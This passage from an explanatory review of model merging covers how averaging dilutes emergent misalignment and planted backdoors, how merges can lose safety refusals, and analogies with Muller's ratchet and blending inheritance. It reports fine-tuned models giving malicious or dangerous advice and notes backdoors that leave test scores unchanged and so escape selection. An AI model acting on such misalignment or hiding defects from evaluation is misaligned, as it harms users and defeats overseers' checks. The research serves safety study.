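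A developer who merged a suspect adapter with a benign one might therefore test the result with the usual general questions, find nothing wrong, and release a model that still gives patients dangerous advice. Checking a merge requires questions from the field each adapter was trained in, which is difficult if nobody knows what the suspect adapter learned.

Zhou and Rodolà found the same order when they repeated the Llama tests with a mathematics adapter and a document-retrieval adapter as partners. Random weights of the same size also gave this order, though for Qwen's financial adapter the two behaviours survived almost equally, at 87% and 88%.

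The partner's size mattered a great deal. Without rescaling, a 10% share of the retrieval adapter removed both behaviours at once. The merge still contained 90% of the misaligned adapter, so the retrieval adapter probably pushed the model back towards good behaviour as well as diluting the defect. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

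#### Why the two behaviours fade at different rates

Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy, meaning that the adapter stores the narrow harmful behaviour in more places than the broad one. When they kept only random subsets of each adapter's weight changes, without merging, the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad one in all 30 comparisons.

However, deleting changes at random also weakens the adapter, unless the remaining changes are scaled up as in DARE. With 60% of the changes left, Qwen kept about 30% of the narrow harm and at most about 10% of the broad misalignment. Diluting the same adapter to 60% of its strength had left 37% of the narrow harm and 10% of the broad misalignment. The two tests may therefore have measured much the same thing, in which case the deletion result doesn't explain the dilution result.

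Work by Li and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. For twelve combinations of model and training data, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data in the base model's internal activity. Closer prompts led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Medical questions are presumably closer to medical training data than general questions, so fine-tuning would push the model harder towards bad answers on them. Merging may then have to dilute the fine-tuning more before the model answers medical questions well again. No experiment has tested this explanation on a merge.

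#### TIES and DARE

In merges where a benign adapter had a 20% share, TIES removed more of both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm than any other method. This is unexpected, because TIES can keep an unshared change at full size, and trimming alone shouldn't remove the defect. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the Qwen medical adapter's changes, 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm survived.

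| Method | Qwen: broad misalignment kept (%) | Qwen: narrow harm kept (%) | Llama: broad misalignment kept (%) | Llama: narrow harm kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 55 | 70 | 44 | 69 |
| DARE | 56 | 76 | 43 | 69 |
| Trimming small changes only | 40 | 70 | 37 | 61 |
| DARE with TIES | 39 | 59 | 33 | 49 |
| TIES | 26 | 50 | 14 | 36 |

DARE did about the same as the weighted average, which is unsurprising because it preserves that average in expectation. Trimming alone did less damage than TIES, so much of the difference probably comes from the steps TIES takes after trimming, which are electing signs and averaging the values that remain.

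TIES had largely the same effect as a weighted average with a larger benign share. On Qwen, a weighted average with a 30% benign share kept 34% of the broad misalignment and 50% of the narrow harm, while TIES with a 20% benign share kept 26% and 50%. TIES therefore left slightly less broad misalignment at the same level of narrow harm, which would make the problem harder to notice. The difference is small for an experiment with only 480 answers per setting, and one dilution of Qwen kept 51% of the broad misalignment in one experiment and 36% in another.

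The result also conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that backdoors in image models survived TIES almost completely. The defects, models and settings all differed, so it would be unwise to count on TIES either to remove an unshared defect or to preserve it.

All of these merges combined LoRA adapters, which leave parts of the network such as the output layer unchanged. Zhou and Rodolà did not test merges of complete models. They also used only two kinds of bad advice and wrote the financial questions themselves. The judging seems sound, since a human annotator agreed with the language model judge on 90% of 62 answers.

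### An ability that merging did not create

Averaging might also produce an ability that neither of the original models has. Zhou and Rodolà looked for this in activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One oracle had learned to classify what the activity represented, and a second had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third had trained on both tasks together.

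Each oracle had to name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of the oracles had trained on. The two separately trained oracles were right at most 9.5% of the time, while the jointly trained oracle was right 23.7% of the time. Merges of the two separate oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6% across all the merging methods and mixing weights tested. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's performance on classification but only 53% of its performance on naming the secret word.

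The geometry explains part of the failure. A weighted sum of two task vectors always lies in the plane that contains them. For Qwen3-8B, the best such sum reproduced 37% of the squared length of the joint oracle's task vector. Adding the missing part to the base model by itself did nothing, but adding it gradually to the best weighted sum raised accuracy steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. Joint training thus found changes that no weighted sum of the two separate adapters could supply.

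This is reassuring if the ability is a harmful one, but it is a single example. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create an ability of this kind, but they show only that it could not recreate what joint training produced in this case. Two changes that are harmless separately can still interact when averaged, as in the earlier example of a network that multiplies two weights, so the failure to find one useful ability doesn't rule out an unexpected defect.

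### Merges that lost their refusals

The first well-known study of safety in merged language models, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), seems to conflict with the dilution results. Hammoud and colleagues merged general models that usually refused harmful requests with specialist models that often complied. They then gave the merged models 1,733 harmful prompts and counted the safe answers.

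The mixing weights came from either a small grid of values or an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. Both approaches selected weights for accuracy in the specialist's field, and in the paper's own method the search also rewarded refusals. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for merges made with TIES.

| Models merged | Constituents | Grid, for accuracy | Evolutionary search, for accuracy | Evolutionary search, for accuracy and safety |
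|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral + science specialist | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 + biology specialist | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral + mathematics + science specialists | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

The subtitle overstates even these results. Most two-model merges were safer than their less safe constituent, and the Llama merges scored well above the midpoint between their two constituents' safety scores. But some merges tuned only for accuracy were less safe than their least safe constituent, as was a public merge of seven models, made with DARE and downloaded more than 3,000 times. That merge gave safe answers 53.0% of the time, while its constituents ranged from 61.8% to 93.0%.

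Mixing weights explain part of the conflict with Zhou and Rodolà, who fixed each partner's share in advance. A search for accuracy does nothing to limit the share of an unsafe specialist and may increase it. In the first row, merging the same two models gave 61.6% or 78.1% safe answers, depending on what the search rewarded. The safer merge was also slightly more accurate, at 54.2% compared with 52.0%.

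The methods also differed. Hammoud and colleagues mostly used TIES, DARE with TIES, and SLERP, and did not report a plain equal average. Dilution alone would normally leave a merge's score between those of its constituents, so interference or badly chosen weights probably also contributed when a merge scored below all of them.

The most important difference between the two studies is what they measured. Zhou and Rodolà asked harmless questions and looked for malicious answers, which a model gives only if something has pushed it towards malice. The defect is the change the merged models don't share, so averaging with a benign model weakens it. Hammoud and colleagues asked for harmful help and looked for refusals, which a model gives only if it has learned to refuse. Here the unshared change is largely the safety training, which is weakened by averaging with a specialist that lacks it. This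 also fits the low refusal rates of Kozodoi and colleagues' merges, in which only one specialist had learned to refuse.

Dilution can therefore explain both results, and a merge can lose one model's malice and another's caution at the same time.

### Merging a model back towards its base

The same trade-off appears when a model is averaged with its own base, which only shrinks its task vector. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) used this averaging to treat overconfidence, a common side effect of training a base model to be an assistant. On one set of graduate-level science questions, that training raised the models' mean confidence from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

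Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measures the problem. The results below are for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at different points between the base model and the assistant model. The first two measures come from a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Assistant's share (%) | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Instructions followed (%) | Safety score (%) |
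|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 90 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 100 (assistant) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

Halving the task vector cut the calibration error in half and made the model more accurate than either the base model or the assistant. Overconfidence declined gradually, as did the memorisation of news articles in Zaman and colleagues' tests. But the model followed far fewer instructions.

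The safety score, measured on the toxic-language test ToxiGen, fell much faster. Mixing in 10% of the base lowered it by 28 points and reduced the calibration error by about a fifth. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights lost 25 points at the same setting. The Qwen merges scored 57.8% to 59.3%, slightly below the public base model's 60.3%, although Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the base.

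The drop may overstate how much safety training the merge with 10% of the base lost. Gemma scored exactly 43.2% as a base model and in the three merges closest to it, which suggests that all four gave the same answer to every question. A test that models can fail in this way is a poor measure of gradual change. Gemma's score on a separate test of hazardous knowledge changed much less, rising from 56.4% to 58.3% in the merge with 10% of the base.

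## Whether averaging purges errors as genetic recombination does

Researchers often describe merging in the language of breeding, with parent models, offspring and crossover. Sexual reproduction helps a population get rid of harmful mutations by producing varied offspring for natural selection to act on. A plain average of several models' weights produces only one model, so the comparison gives little reason to expect averaging to remove defects in the same way.

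### Muller's ratchet

An asexual organism passes on its whole genome as a block, including any harmful mutations. In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that such mutations should therefore build up over time, and in 1974 Joseph Felsenstein named the process Muller's ratchet.

Lively explains how the ratchet works in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*. At any time, some individuals carry fewer mutations than all the others. This group may be small, and it can disappear by chance if its members die without offspring or if all their offspring acquire new mutations. The group with the next-fewest mutations then becomes the best. Only a mutation that exactly reversed an earlier one could bring the lost group back, and such mutations are very rare.

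The least-loaded class can be tiny even in a large population. Let N be the number of individuals, U the average number of new harmful mutations in each offspring, and s the fraction by which each mutation reduces an individual's reproductive success. John Haigh showed in 1978 that, when new mutations and selection balance, the size of the least-loaded class is

n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

In a population of 100,000, if each genome gains an average of 0.2 harmful mutations per generation and each mutation reduces fitness by 2%, the average individual has ten mutations, and only about five individuals are in the group with the fewest. In a simulation with these values, the population lost its least-mutated group four times in 400 generations. In a separate simulation, an asexual line died out after about 500 generations.

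Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in sexual reproduction, can give a child fewer mutations than either parent, because the child can inherit the undamaged part of each parent's genome. But *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* notes that recombination can't repair a site where the whole population has the mutation. Similarly, the mixing in a merge can't remove a defect that all the constituent models share equally.

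### Two parents with one mutation each

Suppose two parents each have a single copy of every gene and one harmful mutation, and the mutations are at different sites in the genome. Their child inherits each site from either parent with equal probability, independently of the other site.

| Child | Mutation from parent A | Mutation from parent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination, one quarter of children | 0 | 0 | 0 |
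| Recombination, one quarter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recombination, one quarter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recombination, one quarter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Averaging, every child | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Children produced by recombination have one mutation on average, the same as their parents, so recombination alone does not lower the average. But it makes the children differ, and selection can then favour those with fewer mutations. If each mutation halves the chance of survival, the survivors have two thirds of a mutation on average. Without recombination, every child would have exactly one mutation, and selection could not reduce the number.

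Averaging two models with one defect each gives a model with the weight changes behind both defects at half strength. Repeating the merge gives the same model, so there are no variants to select from. Half strength may be too weak for either defect to show, as it was for many of the planted backdoors. The merged model then resembles a carrier of a recessive disease, who has a faulty gene but no symptoms.

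Choosing the mixing weights at random doesn't remove the parents' defects. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a population of language models in which "crossover" means a randomly weighted average of two parents' task vectors. The children differ, but the two weights always add to one, so a child with 80% of parent A's task vector gets 80% of A's defect and 20% of B's, and no mixture of the two is free of both.

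### Blending inheritance

Averaging works much like blending inheritance. In this now-discarded theory, which Darwin and most of his contemporaries accepted, a child's traits are a mixture of its parents' traits.

In an 1867 review of Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that interbreeding would dilute a rare and useful new trait. He called an animal born with such a trait a sport. If it mated with ordinary animals, its offspring would be "intermediate between the average individual and the sport". Their own offspring would be closer still to the average, and after a few generations the advantage would be too small to matter. Jenkin granted that the trait would spread quickly if all the descendants inherited it at full strength, but he thought this contrary to ordinary experience.

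Averaging dilutes a weight change that only one model has, whether the change carries a defect or a skill. Averaging that model with one that lacks the change leaves half of it. Averaging the result with another model that lacks it leaves a quarter, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth remains.

In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out what blending would do to a whole population. Let x and y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the population's mean. Their child differs from it by (x + y)/2. If the parents are unrelated in this trait and the population's variance is v, then

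variance among the children = (v + v)/4 = v/2

If offspring inherited an average of their parents' traits, half of the inherited variation would disappear in every generation. Almost every individual would have to be a mutant to maintain it. Genetic inheritance avoids this loss because parents pass genes on whole, so mating reshuffles the variation without reducing it.

If the parents have correlation r, the children keep a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the variance. This is the earlier formula for averaging models with correlated errors, applied to two models. Someone averaging repeat runs wants to remove the lost variance because it is noise, but a breeder needs that variance for selection to act on.

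### Merging with selection

Some merging methods include selection. A greedy soup selects by validation accuracy, but it accepts or rejects whole models, so it can't keep a model's skill and reject its defect. TIES chooses between opposing changes to a single weight, but by their size rather than their effect on the model's answers.

#### Evolving a recipe

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues used selection to look for good merges. To build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, they started from one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same base. An evolutionary algorithm tried a batch of merge settings, scored the resulting models, and generated the next batch from the settings that worked best.

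They searched in two ways. The first mixed the models' weights using DARE with TIES, which they compare to blending colours. It tried 1,000 settings and chose the one that scored best on 1,069 problems. The second, which is closer to inheriting whole genes, left every layer's weights intact and searched for a sequence of layers from two models. They tested the results on 250 other problems and counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was in Japanese.

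| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| First mathematics model | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Second mathematics model | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES without a search | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, without a search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Evolved mixture of weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved sequence of layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both methods together | 55.2 | 66.2 |

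Searching for better settings raised the score of DARE with TIES by 17 points. The search also led to a higher score than fine-tuning any of the three models on the same 1,069 problems, which reached 43.2% at best.

Choosing whole layers worked less well, and layers are evidently much harder to recombine than genes. The evolved sequence was 6 points better at mathematics than its best parent but worse at general Japanese than all three original models. A layer works on the output of the layers before it, so it may fail after a layer from another model. The search therefore also adjusted the strength of the signal passing between layers, and performance fell by more than 20% without those adjustments. When Akiba and colleagues stacked layers according to a standard recipe, without a search, the model solved none of the problems.

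Mixing weights has a different limitation. The search adjusted only two numbers for each model, its weight in the mixture and the share of its changes to keep. Neither number separates a model's skills from its defects, so reducing the defects tends to reduce the skills too. Geneticists call the equivalent problem linkage, where a harmful gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one. Akiba and colleagues also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, which might have separated some skills from defects, but saw no notable improvement with the limited data they had.

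The evolved mixture may also dilute defects less than a plain average would. Its three constituents had similar weights, which added up to nearly two instead of the one of a plain average. Akiba and colleagues take this as a sign that amplifying the constituents' contributions worked better than interpolating between them.

In another test, selection became less effective when the pool contained more irrelevant models. The evolved merge scored 50.0% with none, between 46.8% and 48.4% with one to four, and 40.8% with eight.

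#### Breeding a population

Akiba and colleagues mostly varied the recipe for merging a fixed set of models. Other methods breed a population, in which merged models become parents. In *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026), each random pair of models produces one merged child, which replaces an existing model if it scores higher. *EvoGM* (2026) uses the best merged models from each round as starting models for the next.

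*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a method, M2N2, that comes closer to recombination. It picks a random split point in the list of weights, then mixes the two parents in one ratio before that point and in the opposite ratio after it. Suppose parent A's defect lies before the split and parent B's lies after it. A child that takes the first part mostly from B and the second mostly from A will have little of either defect, while a child mixed the other way will have most of both. Selection can then favor the first child, provided that the parts still function together.

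M2N2 is also designed to keep the population varied. Each training example carries a fixed amount of credit, shared among the models that solve it, so a model gets more credit for solving examples that few others can. When choosing a second parent, the method favours models that do well on examples the first parent gets wrong.

Abrantes and colleagues tested it by evolving small networks that recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights. An ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster at first with crossover than with random mutations alone, but then settled on a worse solution. They attribute this to crossover making the population too uniform. M2N2 kept more variety and ended up substantially more accurate than the other merging methods. These networks had only 19,210 weights, but they illustrate Fisher's point that repeated blending uses up the differences that further improvement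 depends on.

### Selection removes only what it can measure

Even in biology, recombination fails to purge harmful mutations if selection against them is too weak. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* simulates a population of a billion gut bacteria in which each harmful mutation has only a slight effect. The bacteria's fitness kept declining even when the rate at which recombination reversed mutations, relative to the rate of new mutation, was more than ten times the highest estimated for any bacteria.

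A hidden backdoor is an extreme case of the same problem, since it can leave a model's score unchanged. An evolutionary search will not select against it in that case, and may even favour it if the backdoored model also has a useful skill. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal. Hammoud and colleagues' merges, for example, were safer when the search rewarded refusals as well as accuracy.

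Abrantes and colleagues report that M2N2 preserved some abilities it had not selected for. This is an advantage if those abilities are useful, but the same method could also preserve defects that nobody tested for.

Broader tests would catch more defects, but they make the search slower because every candidate has to be run on them. Much recent work aims to reduce the computation this takes. Crisostomi describes MERGE³, which estimates a model's performance from a small number of questions and reduces the computation for evaluation by a factor of up to 50. Song and Zheng point to Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings and needs far fewer trials than evolution when only the mixing weights vary. Both methods are useful for finding accurate merges, but a smaller test is less likely to include a question that reveals a rare defect.

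### Averaging over many generations

Developers sometimes merge models more than once, as Cohere did with its two rounds of specialists. If merging continued for many generations, would errors build up as they do in an asexual population?

A simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose developers make K copies of a model, fine-tune them separately, average them, and start again from the average. Assume that

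- each copy gains a random error in every generation, with a mean of zero and a variance of u
- all these errors are independent
- fine-tuning neither corrects nor worsens errors from earlier generations

These are assumptions, not experimental findings. The first merge leaves an error with variance u/K. Every copy in the second generation inherits that error in full, and the second merge adds another u/K. After g generations,

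variance of the error with averaging = g × u/K

variance of the error without averaging = g × u

Averaging therefore slows the build-up by a factor of K but does not stop it. The table shows the variance for four copies as a multiple of u.

| Generation | One model, never averaged | Each of four copies before merging | Merged model | Share of the copies' error that they have in common (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
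| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 69 |

Every merge removes the same amount, 0.75u, all of it from the newest errors. In the first generation this is three quarters of the total, but by the tenth it is less than a quarter. All the copies now share the rest, so averaging can't reduce it, just as recombination can't repair a mutation that the whole population carries.

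Averaging does not slow errors that go in the same direction every time, such as a gradual loss of safety training. Suppose each generation also adds a consistent error one tenth the size of a single copy's typical random error. With four copies averaged each generation, the accumulated consistent error would be as large as the typical accumulated random error after 25 generations, and larger after that.

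The third assumption is probably too pessimistic for errors that affect the training task, because fine-tuning tends to correct them. If each round of training removed a tenth of the inherited error, the variance would level off at about 1.3u with four copies and 5.3u with a single model. This correction is the counterpart of selection in biology. Errors that the training data don't reveal would keep accumulating.

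A second experiment by Abrantes and colleagues gives some evidence about repeated merging. They started with two trained networks, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, and bred them without adding random mutations. The ordinary genetic algorithm had low accuracy on average, and its results depended heavily on the first few merges. One would expect this if early merges average out differences that later merges can't recover. But the experiment combined specialists and selected among their offspring, so it doesn't test how fast independent errors accumulate.

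The comparison with Muller's ratchet is also imperfect. Random errors in a weight can be positive or negative, so a new error sometimes partly undoes an old one, whereas harmful mutations are rarely reversed. Developers can also save earlier models and return to one that lacks an inherited defect if they discover it, while an asexual population cannot recover its members with the fewest harmful mutations once they die out.
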